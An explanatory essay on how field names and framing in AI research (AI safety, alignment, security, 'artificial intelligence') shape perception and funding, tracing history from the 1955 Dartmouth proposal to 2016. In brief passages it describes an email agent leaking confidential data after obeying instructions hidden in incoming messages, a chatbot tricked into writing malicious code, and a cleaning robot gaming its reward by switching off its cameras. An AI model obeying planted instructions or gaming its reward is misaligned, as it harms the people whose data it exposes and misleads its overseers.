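# How names and framing in AI research affect public perception and funding

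## What names and frames are, and how they might matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) research builds computer systems that do things that normally take human intelligence, such as writing text. People have renamed the field and its branches many times, and they still disagree about the right words. In the branch that tries to prevent harm, some researchers call their work AI safety, others call it AI alignment or AI security, and many use a technical name that does not mention harm. They argue about this partly because they believe names affect how seriously other researchers take the work, how much money foundations and governments give it, and what the public thinks it is.

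In a hypothetical example, a university team is training an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to handle a company's email. The agent learns by trial and error, earning a reward for each request it handles. The team wants it to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average number of times it sends confidential material outside the company below a fixed limit. Specialists call this constrained reinforcement learning. Some leaks are the agent's own mistakes, while others happen because it follows an instruction that an outsider hid in an incoming message. The team could therefore also present the project as AI safety, because it prevents harm, or as AI security, because it defends against attack. All three names are accurate, and the algorithm, data and results are the same under each.

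A project's name might change what a conference reviewer looks for, such as a new algorithm under one name and a convincing account of the danger under another. A grant officer might have a budget for security and none for safety. A voter who comes across the project in a newspaper probably has no opinion of constrained reinforcement learning, but may well have one of AI safety. The name may also make no difference to any of them, if the reviewer checks the proofs, the officer reads the whole proposal and the voter skips the article.

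### Names, descriptions and message frames

Disputes about wording often conflate names, descriptions and message frames, which differ greatly in length. A name is the word or short phrase people use to refer to a field, method or institution. A description explains in a sentence or two what the named thing is, and may or may not include the name. For example, the work of the team above could be described as "research on training email agents to leak less confidential material". A message frame is a longer text that stresses some aspects of an issue over others. A newspaper column about the email agent could focus on fraud, office jobs, or the prospect that the agent's successors might escape human control.

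A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. If people who read a column about human extinction support more research funding than people who read a column about jobs, the columns made the difference, with all their facts and arguments. Two or three words at the top of a grant application might not have the same effect. Names also give readers less information, so someone who sees only "AI security" has to guess what the research involves. A good description may correct that guess. If a name affects people who see it alone but not people who also see a description, the first group was probably using the name to guess the content.

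### What the main names mean

In the broadest sense of AI safety, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this is the best definition to have. They concede that it does not match practice, since researchers often keep the name for catastrophic risks from future systems or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering.

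The border between AI safety and AI security is also unsettled. AI security roughly means protection against attacks on AI and hostile use of it, but since 2025 officials have also used the term as a replacement for "AI safety". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intention, with safety concerning unintended harm and security concerning deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Under this distinction, the email agent's blunders would be a safety problem and the planted instructions a security problem. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse, and a secure system as one that resists technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code. When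 a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues see a security failure, whereas Bengio and colleagues count harm from malicious misuse under safety.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Glossaries define this term differently too. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, without specifying whose. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants discussed, defines it as the work of creating or modifying a system to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that authors in the field use definitions that are not equivalent.

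AI existential safety has the narrower aim of preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable loss. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish it from AI safety because they judged that the systems of the time could endanger individual lives, as self-driving cars do, but not the species. A technique that makes a car safer might also work on far more powerful systems, or it might fail on them and leave people with false confidence.

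AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, privacy and other social effects of AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) contrasts the ethics community's focus on immediate social impacts with the safety community's emphasis on technical guarantees and long-term risk. Whether ethics is part of safety depends on how safety is defined. Critch and Krueger observed that people often leave fairness and accountability out of AI safety because failures there seldom threaten anyone's physical safety directly. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, both clearly belong in AI safety, since an unfair system does harm.

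### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Psychologists and political scientists have studied the effects of wording for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI, and they use "framing" to mean two rather different things. One is equivalence framing, which puts the same facts in different words. In the classic demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to combat it.

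One group of 152 students chose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of them. Another group of 155 students read about deaths instead. They chose between 400 deaths for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower in this group, at 22%, although both groups had the same options. If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, and the gamble had the same odds and outcomes in both versions.

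Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved feels worth a little less than the one before, so saving 200 lives for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each additional death also feels like a smaller loss than the one before. Going from 400 deaths to 600 therefore feels like a smaller change than going from none to 200, and people gamble to avoid the certain loss of 400 lives.

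Another problem in the paper makes it unlikely that the students simply had different tastes in the two cases. Students faced two money decisions side by side, one about gains and one about losses, and 73% picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. When other students saw the combined results spelled out, all 86 preferred the alternative, which had the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750. The form of the question had led most of the first group to choose the worse pair.

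Emphasis framing draws attention to different facts about the same issue. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether they hear it described as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The two descriptions are not equivalent, so a person who changes sides between them has made no error of logic. In their review *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe how this could work by modeling an attitude as a weighted sum, Σ *v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is how good or bad a person finds the object on attribute *i*, *w*ᵢ is how much that attribute counts, and the weights add up to one. If a voter rates the email agent +6 for convenience and −4 for privacy, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the overall attitude is +3. If a news story about leaks then reverses the weights, the attitude falls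 to −1, even though neither rating has changed.

A change of name can resemble either kind. For a reader who knows exactly what the email project involves, "AI safety" and "AI security" are two labels for the same facts, much like lives saved and lives lost. But the words mean different things, so they give information to a reader who knows nothing else about the project, and it would be odd to call that reader irrational for expecting different research under each name.

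*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 framing experiments on political subjects. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. These results give reason to expect modest effects from names, because a name is shorter than most of the messages in such experiments, researchers and officials hear several rival names for the same work, and awarding a grant is behaviour. But the experiments concern citizens and politics, and a reviewer in a narrow speciality may react to a word that means nothing to anyone else.

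### Four ways a name could matter

The most familiar worry is that people may connect a name with things unrelated to the work it describes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that recent discussion has tied "AI safety" so closely to existential risk that the public may think the whole field is about that risk, and that people who doubt the risk may come to resist safety measures in general. The team with the email agent could then be asked to defend predictions of extinction it never made.

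A name can also set expectations of what the work can do. The usual term for false output that an AI system presents as fact is "hallucination", a word for something that happens in human minds. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), such human-like terms exaggerate what the systems can do. Journalists adopt the terms from research papers in good faith, and their headlines then influence company messaging and research agendas.

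A name can also affect which work people count as part of a field. This can affect funding without changing anyone's opinion. For example, if a foundation invites proposals in "AI safety", someone has to decide whether a project on biased hiring software qualifies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety, and they argue that a field's borders affect who collaborates with whom, whom the public regards as an expert, and which priorities prevail. They draw this argument from the sociology of academic disciplines in general. It is a good reason to look for such an effect in AI, though they do not measure one.

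Finally, listeners may take a name as a sign of which group the speaker belongs to. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes "AI-Ethics" and "AI-Safety" as the names of often opposing camps in 2023, with alignment sometimes a third camp and sometimes part of either. Critics cited in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) object to the safety camp's ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and rationalism (here, a community devoted to better reasoning). A listener who knows of these disputes may draw conclusions about a researcher's friends and politics from the name alone. A careful description of the project would correct a mistaken association with extinction, but it would do little about this problem, because the listener objects to the researcher's associates.

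### Why the effect of a name is hard to isolate

Suppose a research team used to apply for grants in constrained reinforcement learning, now applies under the name AI safety, and wins twice as often. The new name may be the reason, but the team may also have rewritten its proposals around harm when it changed the title. A government may have started funding safety work after an alarming incident. Or the team may have published admired work in the meantime and felt secure enough to use a name it had always preferred. A field's name usually changes along with its content, politics or success, and people consider all of these when they choose the name. Even a team that changes only the title will do so when the new title is in demand.

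The question is what would have happened to the same work, at the same moment, under another name. Nobody can observe that directly, and the available methods vary in how closely they approximate it.

Archived letters, proposals and minutes from the time can establish the order of events, which is enough to rule out some theories. For example, a name that appeared after the funding cannot have attracted it. Archives sometimes also contain a stated reason for choosing the name. They cannot show how a funder would have answered a differently worded letter, and because proposals are meant to persuade, their writers had cause to leave out some of their reasons.

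Interviews and memoirs describe motives and reactions that nobody recorded at the time. The founder of an institute can explain why she rejected a name, which is evidence of what she believed the name would do, though she may have been wrong. People also tend to remember their choices as more deliberate and wise than they were, and a grant officer may sincerely report that wording made no difference without any way of knowing.

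To look for correlations, a researcher collects hundreds or thousands of papers or applications and checks whether those containing "AI safety" do better than the rest. With a sample this large, a single striking case has little effect on the result. The researcher can also match papers by year, topic and university to make the comparison fairer. But matching can't account for factors that nobody recorded, most importantly the quality of the work. If stronger groups favour a certain phrase, the phrase will seem to bring success even if it has no effect.

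A before-and-after comparison follows one institution or programme through a change of name, so many of the things that differ between institutions stay constant. But renamings tend to come with a new minister, mandate or budget, any of which could explain what follows. Comparing it with a similar institution that kept its name helps, provided that the two would have developed alike if neither had been renamed.

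Random assignment can separate the effect of a name from differences between the people who read it. An experimenter takes one description of an email agent, prints "AI safety" above half the copies and "AI security" above the other half, and hands them out at random. With enough readers, the two groups will be much alike in politics, knowledge and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the wording. But if the copies headed "AI safety" also mention extinction, the experiment tests the name and the extra sentence together. The experiment also measures only how a name affects these readers now, given its existing associations, and can't show how the name acquired them. And most participants in such experiments answer a questionnaire, where they can favour more funding without paying for it.

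## Archives: how "artificial intelligence" got its name and when researchers avoided it

Some letters from the grant officers of 1955 survive, as do the recollections of John McCarthy, who asked them for funding. McCarthy was then a young mathematician at Dartmouth College. In August 1955, he, Marvin Minsky, Nathan Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a research project on "artificial intelligence" for the summer of 1956. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012) credits McCarthy with coining the term in that proposal.

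### McCarthy's reasons

McCarthy had other names to choose from. He and Shannon were already editing a book of papers called *Automata Studies*, after the abstract machines that mathematicians use to reason about computation. Norbert Wiener had made "cybernetics" famous in 1948 as a name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early program for proving theorems in logic, proposed "complex information processing", which never caught on. The organisers of a 1958 British symposium chose "Mechanization of Thought Processes".

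An obituary on Stanford University's website, *John McCarthy (1927–2011)*, explains the name "artificial intelligence" as marketing. It says McCarthy had noticed that the title *Automata Studies* stirred up little excitement, so he introduced a better "brand name" at the Dartmouth conference in 1956. But McCarthy had already used "artificial intelligence" in the summer of 1955, and *Automata Studies* did not come out until 1956, so he cannot have been reacting to the public's reception of the book. At most he was reacting to contributors and colleagues who had heard the title in advance.

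McCarthy himself gave a different reason in a review of Brian Bloomfield's edited collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that he invented the term partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, in which a device continuously corrects itself as a thermostat does. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

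This is better evidence than the obituary, because it comes from the person who chose the name and isn't especially flattering to him. But McCarthy called it only one of his reasons, and he was writing more than thirty years later, in a mostly hostile review of authors who had, in his view, invented influences on the founders of AI. His memory could also slip. In the same review he dated a BBC debate to 1974, but the Edinburgh institute AIAI and the computer file of his own notes for the debate both give June 1973. If he remembered his motive correctly, he chose the name so that other researchers would not take him for a follower of Wiener, and he did not mention funders.

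### The Rockefeller Foundation's answer

In that review McCarthy advised historians to look for old proposals and for the memoranda in which agencies justified their grants. The Rockefeller Archive Center has since published material on the Rockefeller Foundation's part in the Dartmouth conference. McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months, and on 30 November 1955 Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison explained that people at the foundation found "this new field of mathematical models for thought" hard to grasp clearly, so they were willing to make "a modest gamble" but hesitated to risk a large sum. He hoped McCarthy would not think them overcautious.

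So the proposal did not get the full amount under its new name, and Morison described the field in his own words. But the foundation's file on the grant is titled "Dartmouth College – Artificial Intelligence – (Computers)", so someone there adopted McCarthy's term, though perhaps only when filing the papers. That person may have added "(Computers)" because they doubted that later readers would understand "artificial intelligence".

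Morison cut the weekly funding only slightly, from the roughly $1,550 McCarthy had requested to $1,500. Most of the reduction came from shortening the conference, as one would expect from an officer worried about how much money he was risking. The name may still have helped, since the foundation might have given nothing to a proposal on automata. This can't be checked, because nobody sent Morison the same proposal under another title.

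The foundation also had reasons to approve the proposal that were unrelated to the name. Warren Weaver, its director of natural sciences, had published *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1949 with Shannon, one of the four applicants. Weaver was restrained about the proposal but let Morison act as he saw fit. The foundation had also paid for Wiener's research on feedback in the human body in the 1940s, so the word "cybernetics" was unlikely to have put it off. That makes it harder to believe that McCarthy dropped the word to please this funder.

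The large sums came later, mostly from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). McCarthy credited luck and J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office. ARPA had new money just when AI researchers were ready to ask for it, and Licklider considered AI relevant to military command and control. McCarthy thought AI would have developed much more slowly if researchers had needed to convince committees of physicists, biologists and engineers. ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review, and officials who already know the applicants have little need to judge their work by its name.

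### Haigh's account of AI as a brand

*Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals, win support and strengthen their position within the new discipline of computer science. In a later column, Haigh makes the stronger claim that they invented the brand to win funding for the Dartmouth workshop. The term did first appear in a funding request, but McCarthy's explanation and Morison's letter give this claim little support.

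In a 2023 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, Haigh calls AI a brand, though not as an insult. He grants that every discipline is a brand in some sense, but AI is unusually vague about which methods it covers. A brand lets people judge a thing by the qualities they associate with its name, without examining it. A modest program for steering a robot around a room could pass for a step towards a thinking machine if it was called AI.

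Haigh's most useful evidence is a comparison of two algorithms. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published a route-finding method called A*, while programming a robot called Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method with no connection to AI. Dijkstra's algorithm explores a map outwards from the starting point, each time choosing the unexplored place with the shortest known route from the start. A* adds an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, which steers the search towards it. If the estimate is zero everywhere, the two algorithms behave identically. Yet A* became part of the history of AI, and its inventors became prominent in the field. Haigh concludes that what counted as AI depended more on people, institutions and funding sources than on technical content.

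The comparison is good evidence that names only loosely reflect the content of research, but much weaker evidence that they bring in money. Haigh does not show that Hart and his colleagues received more funding than they would have under another name. The funding may instead have influenced the name, since a laboratory with a grant for AI has good reason to call its results AI.

The linguist Bender (2026) makes a more hostile version of the argument. She sees the umbrella term as part of a sales pitch, because it suggests that a single technology folds proteins, plays chess and translates, when each task has its own purpose-built system. The objection is fair for much of what has been called AI since 1955, but it has less force against a general-purpose language model that translates, answers questions and writes programs.

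### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

A vague name can also leave a field open to criticism. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for a report on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill (1973) set out to describe how the subject looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. He approved of advanced automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He put everything else in a category called "building robots", which he thought worthwhile only as a bridge between those two.

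McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that this scheme left out the main subject of AI research, which he took to be the structure of information and of problem solving, regardless of who or what solves the problem. He pointed out that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He made the same argument in his notes for the BBC debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), where he complained that Lighthill had not recognised this definition even as something to refute. McCarthy and Lighthill disagreed about whether "artificial intelligence" named a subject at all, and a funder who sided with Lighthill could break up the field and fund only the parts it liked.

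The historian Agar reinterprets the affair in *What is science for?* (2020). As Haigh reads him, AI researchers had blurred the line between particular programs and general intelligence, which let them present narrow results as the beginning of something vast. This left them vulnerable to anyone who asked how the two were connected.

Lighthill's arguments may not have caused the cuts. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. McCarthy described the report's purpose more neutrally, as helping the council decide on requests for support. If Haigh is right, the council had largely made up its mind about Michie before Lighthill began his review, and different wording would not have saved the laboratory.

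Haigh disputes the popular account that the report set off an "AI winter", a period of lost faith and funding that lasted from 1974 to 1980 and spread to the United States. Haigh's evidence includes membership figures from SIGART, the American computing society's special interest group on AI. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what were supposedly the worst years, it had 3,500. The parent society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often phrases appear in a large collection of books. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, while "automata" and "cybernetics" declined sharply.

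American researchers kept adopting the name in the 1970s, which suggests that they were not embarrassed by it. McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford became the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1972, when its work already included computer music and a simulated paranoid patient as well as robots. It still used that name at the end of the decade. In 1979 researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

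Haigh counts people and words, but an AI winter is usually defined by funding. SIGART's membership could grow while professors lost grants, because a computer programmer could join out of curiosity. Haigh accepts that famous laboratories may have suffered, particularly after Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from paying for research without a direct military use. The damage lasted longer in Britain, and a later introduction to Lighthill's report describes a loss of confidence in AI that went on for almost a decade. Haigh therefore makes a strong case that the field did not shrink and its name did not fall out of use in the 1970s, but a weaker case that its leading laboratories did not lose funding.

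### Expert systems and the search for safer names

When the British government returned to the subject in the 1980s, through a research initiative called the Alvey Programme, it funded "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". The documents are solid evidence that officials used another name after the cuts, but they don't show whether officials were avoiding "artificial intelligence" or describing a real change in the work, because by then most AI researchers thought the central problem was how to represent knowledge.

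Americans used the term "expert systems" for programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, such as Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) that people in the 1980s often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". In the Ngram counts, both phrases became more common until they were equally frequent in the late 1980s, which suggests that the new name did not simply replace the old one. Both then declined sharply, "expert systems" faster. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak.

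The newer name gave no lasting protection because the products disappointed buyers. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date. DEC, the computer maker with the best-known success, had 59 technical staff doing this work by 1989.

At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, described a worst case in which military projects failed, start-ups went under and funding for AI dried up. Researchers would then rush to rename their projects, he said. Haigh, who accepts that this AI winter was real, says that events followed McDermott's description by the end of the decade. According to the usual story, researchers did change the names, and spent the 1990s calling their work "machine learning", "informatics" or "knowledge-based systems".

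The evidence that people renamed their AI work is weaker than the story's fame suggests. McDermott was forecasting, and he called the scenario unlikely. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh writes that development groups inside companies could no longer expect the name AI to bring them resources and respect, and that some carried on under other names. His clearest example is "business logic", a 1990s term for much the same rule-based programming that people had sold as expert systems ten years earlier. But vendors had another reason to want a new name, because this programming now came with a new way of spreading software across several computers. Haigh also says that the winter had stigmatised AI, so people were more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning. He quotes no researcher who admits to dropping the name, and no grant application whose title was changed.

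An episode from 2011 is closer to first-hand evidence. Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee and found that few were interested. They may have been avoiding a term with a bad reputation, or they may reasonably have felt that the conference was about something else. By then "AI" had come to mean the manipulation of symbols by logical rules, so "machine learning" was the accurate name for their work on learning from data.

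Researchers had also used other names when AI was in favour. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's and later the leading advocate of expert systems, called his Stanford group the Heuristic Programming Project in the late 1960s. In the 1970s ARPA classed its speech recognition programme as AI, while an IBM group working on the same problem with statistical methods did not think of its work as AI. A count of projects without "AI" in the title would include all of these, even though none of the researchers was avoiding the term because of an AI winter.

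Universities kept the name throughout. Haigh has found no sign that AI courses disappeared, and in the early 1990s he took some himself at Manchester, where four members of staff taught the subject. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, soon became the standard one. Teachers did not depend on the name for money as company research groups did, so companies may have avoided it while universities kept using it. Grants for AI became harder to get, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Showing that applicants changed their wording in response would require following individual researchers through the records and finding projects whose titles changed while their methods stayed the same.

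"Artificial intelligence" came back into use after researchers had avoided it, as few names in computing do. Haigh contrasts it with "electronic data processing" and "management information systems", which vendors and consultants promoted heavily for a while and then replaced. He suggests that "artificial intelligence" survived decades of disappointment because, unlike "knowledge-based system", it draws on science fiction about thinking machines. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it rests on only one surviving name.

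### McDermott's criticism of names inside programs

Eight years before his forecast, McDermott (1976) complained about naming on a smaller scale in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and that its researchers invoked the dignity of science whenever critics pointed this out. According to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, he ridiculed three common mistakes and admitted to making them himself.

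He called one of them "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives a piece of code as a reminder of what it does. It is wishful when the programmer calls the code UNDERSTAND or GOAL (both examples from Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*) without evidence that it does anything like what a person does in understanding or having a goal. The computer would carry out the same steps if the programmer called the code R17. But the name affects people who read the program, including the programmer. If the name were R17, they would have to work out from the code's behaviour whether it understood anything.

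Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a 1971 program "for understanding natural language", illustrates the danger. SHRDLU could answer typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, work out what pronouns referred to, and discuss its own actions. Researchers expected its techniques to lead towards programs that understood language in general, but that did not happen. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even about blocks. But the dialogue in his thesis could have misled readers even without the word "understanding".

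In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy complained that too many AI papers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and announces it without explaining how the program works. Better names would not have solved this problem. He also wished that the inventors of general methods would express their hopes more guardedly.

Later critics have applied McDermott's objection to the name of the whole field. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang called "artificial intelligence" a poor choice of words and thought that "applied statistics" would have caused less confusion. Haigh agrees that people have always used "AI" to market technologies with little connection to cognition. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), he argues that the name primed customers to believe that the language models of the time had capabilities they lacked. McDermott asked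 whether a program does what its name implies, so a word that was wishful for SHRDLU may be fair for a more capable system.

Haigh also answers Chiang that "applied statistics" would have misdescribed the field for decades, because the AI programs of the 1960s to 1980s mostly manipulated symbols by rules and used no statistics. A word borrowed from the mind can also stop misleading people. In 1945 John von Neumann described the parts of a computer as organs and neurons, and its internal store as a memory. Haigh points out that "memory" was as jarring then as talk of electronic brains, but people who buy a computer with more memory today don't expect it to remember them.

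## Participants' accounts: how "AI safety" became the name of a field

Many of the people who argued over the name "AI safety" have explained their preferences in papers, blog posts and forum comments. They tend to be recommending one name over another, and they often write from memory. Readers can check these recollections against texts from the time.

### Four names in twenty years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He hoped to see what he called "Friendly AI" built. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he used the term for any system that reliably benefits people and does not harm them, whether or not it has anything like friendly feelings. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, say formal work on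 the subject began in the 2000s, when theorists started to model an advanced AI as a rational agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value. The term "Friendly AI" suited machines that did not exist yet, but it was of little use to an engineer whose speech recogniser failed on unfamiliar accents. Newcomers could also easily think it meant a polite robot.

"AI safety" has no equally clear author. It was in use by 11 January 2015, when *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a news item from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, distinguished "AI scientists" from "AI safety researchers". Its examples of safety researchers were Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. All three were known for worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But the name doesn't specify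 how bad a harm has to be, and other people soon read it more broadly.

"AI alignment" has a better documented history. A contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong forum discussion, traces it to a November 2014 essay in which Stuart Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem". Two researchers had used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but hardly anyone cited it. Yudkowsky adopted "alignment" in 2015, and Paul Christiano, another AI theorist, did so in 2016. Christiano still preferred "AI control" for the problem of ensuring that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing", but by 2018 he had renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment. That year a newsletter and a website, the Alignment Forum, popularized the term. Russell later switched to "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and finally "the problem of control".

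Another contributor to the discussion had seen Yudkowsky and a colleague recommend "alignment" as the name for the control problem. As this contributor understood it, the two wanted to separate existential risk from the other ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to include. The narrower term doesn't cover harm from people who deliberately misuse a system that follows their instructions.

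"AI existential safety" is the most recent of the four. When Critch and Krueger put the term in the title of their 2020 research agenda, they knew of no other technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. They wrote for researchers already interested in the risk and did not try to prove that it was likely. They admitted that they were neglecting many other safety problems and social issues.

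### Krueger's explanation of "AI safety"

Krueger (2026), in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, writes that people adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He views this as an effort to make existential safety respectable, and thinks they did it by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He considers the effort partly successful, but says it diluted the name and that people then popularised "existential safety" to counter the dilution. When he became a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), he found that his fellow director, Yarin Gal, accepted "AI safety" as a name for his own work but not "existential safety".

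Documents from 2015 support Krueger's account of the widening. That January the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began the attached research agenda, published under the same title, with short-term priorities such as unemployment, autonomous weapons and privacy. Self-driving cars come up repeatedly, in questions about who should be liable for their accidents, how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and how it should hand control back to a driver.

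Russell and colleagues waited until the second half of their paper to discuss systems that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks. They argued that some research on such systems was worth paying for even if the systems were unlikely, much as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

The letter's breadth won it signatures from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but also from Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. The following year Etzioni published an article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. However, the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the letter. Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so the name that Krueger is trying to explain was not what persuaded Etzioni to sign.

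This broad programme came to be called "AI safety" when it received funding. Elon Musk pledged $10 million in response to the letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as explaining, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The researchers had endorsed research on robust and beneficial AI. The call for proposals stayed closer to the letter's wording, and *Communications of the ACM* reported that applicants had to focus on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial". But the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter*, published in August, described the winners as "37 AI safety research teams", including one studying the economic effects of AI and another studying how to keep AI weapons under human control. The institute's website now lists the scheme as the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

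Within eight months, a phrase that CSER had used for a handful of people worried about superintelligence also covered economists and weapons specialists. Krueger is right that the phrase broadened, and he gives the right year. His account of the motive is harder to confirm, and he presents it as his own view. He did not draft the letter. Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey did, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

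Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave another reason for wanting breadth. It added $1,186,000 to Musk's money because there were more good proposals than he had agreed to pay for. Its staff thought the field was too young for anyone to know which research directions would matter once AI became dangerous, so they hoped to fund people from many backgrounds. That reason would apply even if nobody had found the subject embarrassing. But they also called the programme the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety, and they cared whether the academics who applied would feel it had been worth their time. This is close to the wish for acceptance that Krueger describes, although the staff were writing about the grants and not the name.

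The organisers also funded more speculative work openly, so if they meant the talk of self-driving cars to hide an interest in superintelligence, it hid little. One grant went to a MIRI researcher for a project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute received about £1 million for a joint centre. In *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), CSER quoted its promise to "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI".

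### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Krueger's example of the widening is a paper by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its first author, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy review applications for the 2015 grants, and another author, Christiano, had led one of the winning projects.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) has the phrase in its title but is mostly about "accidents". It defines these as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when designers give a machine learning system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make other errors in building it. It introduces "AI safety" only as a term that public discussions often used for the effort to prevent such accidents.

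"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room. If it earns its reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop. Habits that worked on a factory floor might do damage in an office. Asking a person about every object on the floor would take too long, so engineers also need another way to supervise the robot. They could start experiments on all five problems with the systems available in 2016.

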